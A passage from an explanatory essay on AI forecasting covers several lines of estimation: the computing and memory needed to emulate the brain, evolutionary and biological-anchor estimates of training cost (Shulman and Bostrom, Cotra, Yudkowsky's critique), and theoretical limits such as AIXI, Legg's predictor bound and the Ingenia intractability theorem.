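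These figures cover only running the program, and finding it can take far more computation. Carlsmith mentions an image-recognition network that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Hanson and Moravec (1998) discussed whether computing power limited AI progress. Moravec called computing power "the pacing factor". Hanson asked whether he meant the power of the typical researcher's computer. If so, Hanson pointed out, somebody could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If progress depended mainly on hardware, concentrating the hardware should help more than having many people with ideas. In recent years AI companies have spent heavily on both hardware and researchers, which suggests that neither can fully replace the other.

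### Today's chips, and why memory may run out first

Nvidia's B200, a chip that AI companies started installing in large numbers in 2025, can perform up to about 4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers. Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be precise enough for a synapse. If so, one chip can perform more than four times his middle estimate of the brain's computation, and about 22 chips can match the top of his range.

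xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which together perform about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. That would be enough for 200,000 brains at 10^15 FLOP/s each, but only a tenth of one brain on the highest estimate, from the seven-layer network.

If Carlsmith's middle estimate is right, AI companies have had enough computing power for an AGI for years and have lacked only the right software. If the estimate is a million times too low, even their biggest clusters have only recently come close. We can't tell which is right from the absence of AGI so far, because it is consistent with both.

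Carlsmith's estimates assume that a computer has all the memory it needs and can move data without delay, but real computers often fall short of this. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network the size of the human brain but could not store the strengths of all its synapses, which would have filled 10,000 terabytes, so his program had to recreate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

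The B200 has the same problem. It holds 192 gigabytes in fast memory and can read about 8 terabytes a second. Suppose a model has 10^15 synapses, stores one byte for each, and receives one spike per synapse per second:

- The arithmetic, at one FLOP per spike, takes about a quarter of one chip.
- Reading a byte for every spike takes 125 chips.
- Storing all the bytes takes about 5,200 chips.

This model therefore needs over 20,000 times as many chips for storage as for arithmetic. With a tenth as many synapses, it would still need about 520 chips. The chips would also have to send spikes to one another, which could slow them down further. AI Impacts estimated the brain's capacity at roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s by comparing how fast brains and supercomputers pass messages through a network.

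Language models run into the same limit. The largest Llama 3 model, at one byte for each of its 405 billion weights, needs three B200s to hold it. When answering a single user, the chips read every weight for each fragment of a word they produce. They can do that about 59 times a second, which uses well under 1% of their arithmetic capacity. Companies use more of that capacity by answering many users at once, so that each reading of the weights serves all of them.

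### Will AGI cost too much to run?

Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, used the brain to argue that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), they multiplied the probabilities of ten events that they thought all had to happen and got 0.4%. Their "transformative AGI" is more demanding than AGI as most people define it, because it has to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for no more than a human would cost, which they set at $25 an hour.

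The lowest of the ten probabilities, 16%, was for running costs falling below $25 an hour. They estimated that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s and that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the brain. They expected hardware to improve by at most about 100 times within 15 years, so an AGI would have to run on about a thousandth of the brain's computation to meet the $25 threshold. They were 80% confident that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and ten thousand times as much. If that uncertainty follows a bell curve over orders of magnitude, the chance that a thousandth or less would be enough is about 17%, close to their 16%.

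Their view of hardware has held up so far. A hundredfold improvement in 15 years requires about 36% a year, or 85% every two years. The B200 followed the H100 by about two years and does roughly 60% more 8-bit arithmetic per watt, which is short of that pace.

Their figure for the brain is far more doubtful. Some cloud companies charged roughly $5 an hour for a B200 in 2025. At that price, with the chips fully used, 10^20 FLOP/s would cost about $110,000 an hour, Carlsmith's 10^15 about $1, and the top of his range about $110. These estimates differ so much that it hardly matters whether a chip rents for $3 or $10 an hour.

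Putting the brain at 10^15 FLOP/s and keeping their other assumptions raises the 16% to nearly 80%. At 10^17, it would be about 56%. Even 80% would raise their overall estimate only from 0.4% to about 2%, because they also doubted other steps, such as inventing AGIs that learn faster than humans (40%) and building enough chips and power plants (46%). The 46% should rise too, since they acknowledge that building enough chips would be easy if AGI needed few of them. Raising it to 95% would bring the overall estimate to about 4%. Their low estimate therefore depends partly on the brain figure and partly on several separate doubts about software, robots and politics.

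Memory is a better basis than arithmetic for arguing that a brain model would be expensive to run. Storing 10^15 synapses on B200s would cost about $26,000 an hour. Identical copies of an AGI could share the stored values, but if each copy had to read a byte for every spike, it would occupy 125 chips and cost about $625 an hour. With 10^14 synapses and a spike every ten seconds, the cost would fall to about $6 an hour. So even if the arithmetic costs only a dollar an hour, a synapse-by-synapse model of a brain could be too expensive for most jobs.

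An AI built from scratch doesn't have to store that much. The three chips that hold the largest Llama 3 model cost about $15 an hour, and many users can share them. That model is not an AGI, and an AGI might need much more memory. But to conclude that running costs will keep AGI out of reach until 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have to show that an AGI needs nearly as much memory as a brain, or far more arithmetic than Carlsmith thought likely.

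## How much computation would it take to find a design for AGI?

Human intelligence evolved without anyone understanding how to design it, so people could in principle produce it the same way, by running an artificial evolution until something intelligent appears. The computation this would take is an upper bound on the computation needed to find a design. Moravec was already arguing from evolution in 1976, when he compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. In 2010, Chalmers reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by purely mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people probably can too, before long.

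*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. The argument from problem difficulty, which includes no claim about computers, is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be terribly hard, so engineers should find some solution of their own. Both arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck.

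### Replaying a billion years in one

Shulman and Bostrom estimated the cost of repeating evolution's search as follows:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the 10^5 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom raised this to 10^25 to cover all other animals. (Humans before agriculture had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them, so they hardly affect the total.)
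2. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life, so every second it must simulate 10^25 neurons for 10^9 seconds each. That is 10^34 neuron-seconds.
3. The last step is to multiply by the cost of simulating one neuron for one second, which depends on how detailed the model is.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP per neuron per second | FLOP/s to replay evolution in a year |
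|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The paper gives a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches the table, but the lower end is a thousand times too low for the stated inputs. It would be right only if simulating a neuron took one FLOP every seventeen minutes.

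The paper goes on to claim that a century of Moore's law would not close the gap, and the corrected figure of 10^34 FLOP/s supports this better than the printed 10^31. The fastest supercomputer at the time did 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were getting ten times faster every 6.7 years. At that rate, speed would increase by a factor of about 10^15 in a century, which would just reach the printed figure. Reaching the corrected one would take about 120 years. xAI's Colossus cluster, at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, would need about 50 trillion years to finish the least computationally demanding version of the replay.

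### What engineers could leave out

Nobody looking for a design for AGI would repeat all of evolution. Engineers have electricity, so they don't need to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Much of natural selection also had nothing to do with intelligence, including the contest between immune systems and parasites.

Even where intelligence was useful, evolution often selected against it, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. An animal that will probably be eaten within a month gains little from being able to learn. Engineers could reward intelligence directly, with tests that get harder in small steps. They could also avoid retrying the same lethal mutations, and notice when a whole population is stuck on a mediocre design. They might also be able to judge a candidate from a short test, without simulating its brain for an entire life.

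Shulman and Bostrom thought these savings could come to 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to narrow that down. With a starting requirement of 10^34 FLOP/s, artificial evolution would need 500 million clusters the size of Colossus after a saving of 5 orders of magnitude, 5,000 after a saving of 10, and only a phone after a saving of 25. This range is too wide to support a prediction that artificial evolution will soon be practical.

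The calculation also omits the computation needed to simulate an environment. Animals evolved in a physical world that nobody had to compute, but artificial animals need a simulated one. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people therefore shouldn't treat the computation done by animals' brains as a true upper bound. This objection is partly right, since simulating every molecule of the environment would be hopeless, and letting robots evolve in the real world might take millions of years. But Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is a copy of nature. If a fairly simple artificial world is good enough, simulating it adds little to the total computation.

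The argument from problem difficulty doesn't depend on any of these numbers. Shulman points out in his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* that people easily make some things that are hard for evolution to produce, such as supersonic flight and nuclear fission, because people can plan and use theories. If planning helps with intelligence too, people should need much less computation to find a design than evolution did. But that is reassuring only if evolution didn't fail to produce intelligence on a vast number of planets before it succeeded on one.

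### Everyone who asks lives where evolution succeeded

Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life, anyone who wondered how hard it was for intelligence to evolve would live on a planet where it had. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved.

The same problem doesn't arise for bat sonar. People could have evolved on a planet without sonar, so if it were extremely unlikely to evolve, we probably wouldn't find it here. Its presence on Earth is therefore decent evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, in a way that the presence of human intelligence is not.

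How much our existence tells us depends on an unsettled dispute about how to reason from the fact that one exists. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know this, and you find yourself in room 7.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some group, called the reference class. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, the chance was 1%. Once you learn that you are in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99%.

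Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms favours heads by a hundred to one, which brings the probability of heads back to 50%.

If the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings, then under the self-sampling assumption our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because every member of the class finds that evolution succeeded, whether intelligence is common or extremely rare. The self-indication assumption strongly favours easy evolution. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us, which multiplies the odds of easy evolution by 10^1000. Under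 this assumption, even someone who started with evidence favouring hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolving intelligence is not hard.

That conclusion is suspiciously strong for one drawn without any fossil evidence. The self-indication assumption has other equally strange consequences. If you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, the assumption makes you certain that you live in one. It can also turn a slight suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty. Shulman and Bostrom don't reject the assumption on these grounds, but anyone who does has to rely on the details of evolution's history instead.

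### Crows and octopuses

Clever animals on other branches of the tree of life are useful evidence, because the selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors.

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains, good memories and some use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools. So evolution produced learning, memory and tool use several times after the wormlike ancestor appeared. None of these abilities can have needed a one-in-10^1000 accident, unless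 that accident had already happened in the ancestor.

That exception is the main weakness of the evidence. Octopuses, crows and people all inherited neurons from that ancestor, and perhaps some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many lineages and look very different, but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

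Crows, elephants and people could also have shared some luck in their surroundings, for instance if an asteroid cleared the way for all three. That kind of luck matters less for AI, since engineers don't depend on such events. Luck in the evolution of neurons would matter more, because if real neurons contain some trick that took extraordinary luck to find, engineers might have to rediscover it. Since 2012, the success of networks built from very crude artificial neurons has made this less likely, although the abilities that machines still lack could depend on such a trick.

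Crows and octopuses are much less intelligent than people, perhaps because their brains work in a way that can't be extended much further, as a chess program can't be extended to write a contract. No other species has independently reached human-level intelligence. This isn't strong evidence that it's hard to reach, because the first species to get there tends to take over the planet, and people seem to have eliminated their closest rivals.

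### How many unlikely steps can there have been?

The selection effect doesn't determine when we evolved, so the timing is another clue. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and should stay habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion, so intelligence appeared about four-fifths of the way through that period.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of our appearance on Earth is evidence against intelligence evolving easily. We have no idea how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, and it would be a coincidence if that time were close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should expect to have appeared early. We did not, so it is probably much longer, in which case most planets like Earth never produce intelligence. The argument is sensible, but it depends on starting with almost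 no view about how long evolution takes.

Timing also limits the *number* of unlikely steps, which is more useful for estimating the difficulty of AI. Hanson illustrated this with a row of locks that somebody must pick by trial and error within an hour. The expected times for the three hardest are 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails, but we hear only about the successes. In one of Hanson's successful examples, those three locks took about 15, 17 and 19 minutes. Anyone who picks every lock within an hour must have picked each one quickly, so the times don't indicate which lock was hardest. The time left at the end is also about as long as a typical gap between hard locks.

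A hard step in evolution is one that would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. If there are n such steps, one after another, and the planet does produce intelligence in time, the chance that it does so within the first four-fifths of the habitable period is

0.8^n

The chance is 80% with one hard step, 51% with three, 21% with seven, and about 1% with twenty. Our date is therefore unsurprising if there were a few hard steps, but it is strong evidence against dozens or hundreds. The model would underestimate the number of hard steps if disasters often undid earlier ones, though Shulman and Bostrom think this makes less difference than it seems.

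Hard steps should also be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. If the last of seven came just before modern humans, the chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from chimpanzees' is under 1%. So at most one hard step probably separates a chimpanzee's brain from ours. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reaches the compatible conclusion that improvements don't seem to have become drastically harder to find, since getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting to *Homo erectus* from the more apelike *Australopithecus*.

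AI researchers don't have to solve several of the best candidates for hard steps, such as the origin of life and of multicellular organisms. The evolutionary record therefore gives moderate support to the idea that a design for intelligence isn't absurdly hard to find, and much stronger support if one accepts the self-indication assumption. Some theorists still argue from complexity theory that evolution was lucky and that deliberate design is intractable.

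### The genome limits length, not search

The size of the human genome is another measure of what engineers have to find, because DNA stores the results of evolution. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so takes 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses would take more than 100,000 times as much, which is why Kurzweil told Allen that the genome must specify repeating patterns.

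Kurzweil had already used the argument in 2010, in a dispute with the biologist P. Z. Myers. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes Kurzweil's figures of 800 million bytes for the raw genome and about 50 million after compression, since much of it is repetitive. Myers had attacked him after press reports suggested that he wanted to work out the brain's design from the genome. Myers objected that nobody can read that design from the sequence, because the genome codes for proteins and for the switches that turn genes on and off, and a brain results only when billions of cells interact with one another and with their surroundings.

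Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to do so. He was claiming only that the genome limits how much information a brain contains before experience adds more. A Slashdot commenter thought even this was wrong, and compared the genome to the file for a web page, which can be tiny because it only links to pictures stored elsewhere.

The quality of the comparison depends on how much information is stored outside the genome. A fertilised egg contains working machinery that the DNA needs, and the womb supplies signals, so the total is somewhat above 750 megabytes. Development also relies on the laws of physics and chemistry. Those laws take very little space to write down, but working out their consequences, such as how a protein folds, takes a lot of computation. Myers was right that going from genome to brain would take enormous computation and knowledge, and Kurzweil's claim about *length*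 is roughly right.

A short description can still be very hard to find. There are about 10^301 different programs of just 1,000 bits, so nobody could try them all. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Even 10^40 trials would only be enough to try every string of about 133 bits, or 17 bytes. If we also assume that Earth was the one lucky planet in 10^1000, that adds about 415 bytes. If even a thousandth of the genome had to be right for intelligence to work, evolution can't have found it by guessing. It must have found nearly all of it through small changes that each helped a little, with at most a few crucial steps due to luck. That makes the problem look better suited to other methods that work by small improvements, including machine learning.

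### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined several of these quantities into a forecast of "transformative AI". In an interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every twenty-five. Because she defined it by its effects, a system could in principle meet the definition without being an AGI.

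A biological anchor is a quantity taken from biology and used to estimate the computation needed to create AGI, or in Cotra's case transformative AI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes her six:

- The *lifetime* anchor assumes that training takes as much computation as one human brain performs between birth and the age of 32.
- The *evolution* anchor assumes that it takes as much as all animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra put this at about 10^41 FLOP. The cheapest version of Shulman and Bostrom's replay, run for its full year, comes to about 3 × 10^41.
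- Three *neural network* anchors assume a network about as powerful as the brain, and use the measured behaviour of existing networks to estimate how much training it would need.
- The *genome* anchor assumes a model with as many adjustable values as the genome has bytes, trained by a process that resembles evolution.

The neural network anchors differ in how long the model must act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra called this the effective horizon length. A model that predicts text gets a verdict on every word, while a model learning to run a company might have to wait months. The cost of training is

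FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose a model uses 10^15 FLOP for each second of experience and needs 10^13 examples. Training then takes 10^28 FLOP if each example lasts a second, and nearly 10^33 if each lasts a day. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra put 65% of the weight on these three anchors and only 5% on the lifetime anchor, and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

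She then estimated how soon companies could afford such training runs, using trends in computing prices, companies' willingness to spend, and improvements in algorithms. *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that this gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) rejected the whole method. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues with an imaginary version of Moravec, who had predicted in 1988 that computers would match the brain's processing power by about 2010 and that AI would arrive at the same time. Computers reached the processing power Moravec predicted, but AI did not arrive with it.

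In Yudkowsky's view, when AGI arrives depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power they would need to build one with that knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the available computing power from a graph. Knowledge is much harder to measure, and they know almost nothing about how much computing power a given level of it would require. So a precise figure for available computing power isn't enough to predict the date.

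Yudkowsky also doesn't think biology can supply the missing value, because brains and computers use computation differently. A neuron can fire at most a couple of hundred times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things in parallel, while a computer can do billions of steps one after another. A fast serial processor can always imitate a thousand slow parallel ones by taking turns, but the reverse isn't always possible because some steps need the result of the step before. Synapses are also noisy, so a brain needs a lot of computation to do exact arithmetic. Yudkowsky concludes that a builder who really understood intelligence could match a person with less computation than the brain uses, while one who understood nothing might need any amount.

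This criticism is convincing against anyone who treats a biological quantity as the amount of computation AGI would actually require. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, answered that Cotra's report doesn't need to make that assumption. In his essay *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agrees with most of the criticisms but still finds the method useful for bounding the date. If AI could arrive by 2052 through expensive training with methods much like those of 2020, a better idea would only make it arrive sooner.

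Karnofsky's reading is more defensible, although it requires at least one of the anchors to be sufficient. Cotra assumed an 80% chance that the methods of 2020 would work, given a large but not astronomical amount of computation and data. Biology can't establish that they would, because a brain-sized network trained on a brain's worth of computation might still learn the wrong things.

### Past the lifetime figure

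The lifetime anchor is the only one that existing training runs have clearly reached. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's middle estimate, thirty years of it comes to

10^15 × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, roughly a third of the 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in a lifetime on this estimate. Training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4 in 2025, or about 500 lifetimes of brain computation.

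Grok 4 is not an AGI, so unless the estimate for the brain is much too low, a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough to produce one with the learning algorithms and data that Grok 4's makers had. Even if the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, training Grok 4 took about five lifetimes' worth. But if every neuron needs as much computation as the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to imitate one, a lifetime comes to about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took less than a thousandth of that.

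AGI may not require more than 10^24 FLOP. A child learns to think within one lifetime, which is about 10^24 FLOP if the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, so some learning algorithm can do it with that much computation. But the lifetime anchor leaves out the perhaps 10^41 FLOP that evolution took to find the child's genome. Commenters on a later post by Cotra disagreed about how much this inheritance matters. One said that brains at birth are more like networks that evolution has already trained than blank slates. Another replied that the genome is far too small to hold much knowledge compared with what a person learns.

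Both could be right, because a small amount of information can greatly reduce the learning needed. A few hundred megabytes might specify a learning algorithm and a set of inborn rewards that let a child learn from far less experience than a language model needs. Engineers who lack that algorithm can partly make up for it with more computation, and the 500 lifetimes of computation used for Grok 4 may be an example. Evolution's 10^41 FLOP is still about 200 trillion times what Grok 4 took.

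### Cotra's revisions and the error in the forecast

Two years after her report, Cotra brought her forecast forward. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*).

Cotra's most important reason was that she no longer thought the model had to do nearly everything a scientist working remotely can do, as she had imagined in 2020. She now thought automating most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems could quickly develop the rest. That needs a smaller model, and one that can learn mostly from short tasks, because programmers have produced huge amounts of code to learn from and AI research lends itself to trying many small changes. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten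 times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated.

Cotra acknowledged that the numbers were uncertain. She suspected she was changing her mind too slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier report look unreasonable. She also noted that most of her friends expected AI soon, which put pressure on her in the other direction.

By 2026 even the revised dates looked late to many people. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander (2026) attributes most of the error to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI's later figures put the improvement at about 200%, a tripling. Computing also grew faster than expected. As a result, *effective* training compute, which counts both hardware and better algorithms, grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected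 3.6. Over five years, that multiplies it by about 140,000 instead of about 600. (Alexander gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which appears to be a slip for 10^41.)

Cotra had warned that she had researched this part least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. But researchers had already found the easy improvements for that old task, while frontier methods still had plenty of room to improve. She also used a single value for the rate instead of a range, which made the forecast look more certain than it was.

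John Crox, a later analyst, put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of the model and got a forecast of AGI in 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the model was basically sound, which is too generous because a model with several adjustable numbers is easy to fix after the fact, and AGI has not arrived to confirm the new date. Alexander also points out that removing the odder anchors, such as evolution, barely changes the result. The forecast therefore depended less on biology than its name suggests.

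The error concerned the growth of knowledge about how to build AI, which Yudkowsky had called hard to extrapolate. He had also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, partly because he thought researchers would find a new approach if the existing one would take until the 2050s. So far they have mostly improved the existing approach, and its progress has been steady enough to measure, which he had not expected.

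## Has mathematics shown that AGI is intractable?

Cotra's forecast assumed that the methods of 2020 would probably work, given enough computation. Some cognitive scientists think they have proved that no realistic amount of computation would let a machine learn to behave like a person. With unlimited computation, however, a general intelligence is surprisingly easy to describe.

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published a mathematical description of such an agent, which he called AIXI. It repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, and treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about them. It chooses each action as follows:

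1. It discards every program that would have produced different observations or rewards from the ones it has received.
2. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^−length, with the length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more.
3. It works out how much reward each action would eventually lead to under each program, and takes the action with the highest weighted average.

Suppose only two programs are left, one of 10 bits and one of 13. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, so the shorter one gets a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. In the shorter program, a red button gives 1 point and a blue button gives nothing. In the longer one, red gives nothing and blue gives 5. If AIXI can press only once, the expected reward is about 0.89 points for red and 0.56 for blue, so it presses red. If blue gave 10 points in the longer program, its expected reward would be about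 1.11 and AIXI would press blue.

No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Hutter therefore described a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per action. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will earn. AIXItl ignores any program that it can't prove never overestimates, and follows the highest estimate among the rest. Hutter proved that it does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof. Apart from a one-off search for proofs at the start, the cost of each action is about

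t × 2^l

If l = 100 bits and t = 1,000 steps, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 possible 100-bit strings, so one action takes about 1.3 × 10^33 steps. xAI's Colossus cluster, at 2 × 10^20 steps a second, would take about 200,000 years. But 100 bits is only about the length of the line "print(2 + 2)", which is far too short for an intelligent program. At 200 bits, one action would take the cluster about 2.5 × 10^35 years. If Sutton is right that the core of an AGI fits into five pages of code, that might be 120,000 bits, and the number of possible strings of that length, 2^120,000, has more than 36,000 digits.

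AIXItl therefore gives an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, if some program within the limits would be an AGI and has the required proof, but the bound is useless in practice. In the comments on *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader called AIXItl provably smarter than the human brain. The post's author replied that this was true only if one ignored a slowdown of 2 to the power of the length of a program that emulates the brain. Hutter's formula supports this reply. Another reader said that going through every program is the best method only for someone who knows nothing about the problem. Engineers know something about the world, so they can skip nearly all the programs AIXItl would try.

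### Powerful predictors must be complex

In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved a limit on how short a fast program as general as AIXI could be. He considered predictors, which are programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess what comes next. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. The complexity of a sequence, or of a predictor, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that any computable predictor able to learn *every* sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of roughly n or more.

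For any predictor, the proof constructs a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what the predictor predicts. For example, the sequence is 010101... if the predictor always predicts that the last digit will repeat, and 000000... if it predicts that the digits will alternate. The program that generates the sequence runs the predictor and outputs the opposite digit, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. A 1,000-bit predictor must therefore fail on some sequence that a program of only slightly more than 1,000 bits can generate.

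Legg also showed that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents mathematicians from proving the full power of predictors beyond a certain level of complexity, so although very powerful predictors exist, nobody could identify one by proof alone.

Legg's result is a real obstacle to an elegant theory of everything a mind might learn, but a much smaller obstacle to AGI, which doesn't have to learn every sequence. If people are computable predictors too, then each person also has a sequence they would never learn to predict, yet people are still generally intelligent. A programmer also doesn't have to write the complexity by hand, because a short learning algorithm can produce an enormously complex model from a large amount of data. Legg's lower bound on the length of a finished predictor doesn't limit how quickly someone could produce one.

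### The Ingenia theorem

A claim about how hard it is to *find* an intelligent program needs a different kind of proof, from complexity theory. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n³. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle but every method needs resources that grow too fast to supply, such as a number of steps that grows as 2^n. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n is about 10^30.

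Researchers usually show that a problem is intractable by showing that it is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, the family of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no fast method, but nobody has proved it. These intractability results therefore depend on a conjecture, though a very well-supported one.

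Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating human-like or human-level cognition by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many error-free examples of what people do in different situations as she has time for, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so the program she wants exists.

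Her task is called AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n bits, B is the set of possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. Dr Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

probability that A(s) is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction on the right is the score a program would get by choosing at random. The extra term, ε(n), can be tiny as long as it doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 10 of them are human-like in any given situation, and situations are 1,000 bits long. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time, so with ε(n) = 1/n, a program that was right 1.1% of the time would be good enough. Dr Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time she tries, as long as her probability of success is not negligible in the same sense.

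According to the Ingenia theorem, AI-by-Learning is intractable even with this very low bar. The proof is a *reduction*. Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone who could solve AI-by-Learning quickly could also quickly solve a different problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 to be hard. In that problem, a source produces strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1. The source is guaranteed to be one of two types. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which type it is.

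This sounds easy, since the two types are so different. But a source can look random to everyone who doesn't know the right program, and finding that program may be very hard. The reduction goes like this:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a fast method that solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from the unknown source, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. It returns a program.
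3. Test that program on new examples from the same source.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
5. If it clearly beats a coin toss, the source is predictable. If not, the source is effectively random.

For instance, suppose the method reliably gets at least 51% right on a predictable source, and no program can get more than 50.1% on a random one. With 100,000 test examples, the method would get at least about 51,000 right on the predictable source and at most about 50,100 on the random one. Luck typically changes these counts by about 160, so the two sources are easy to tell apart. The whole procedure is fast, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia can't have a fast method.

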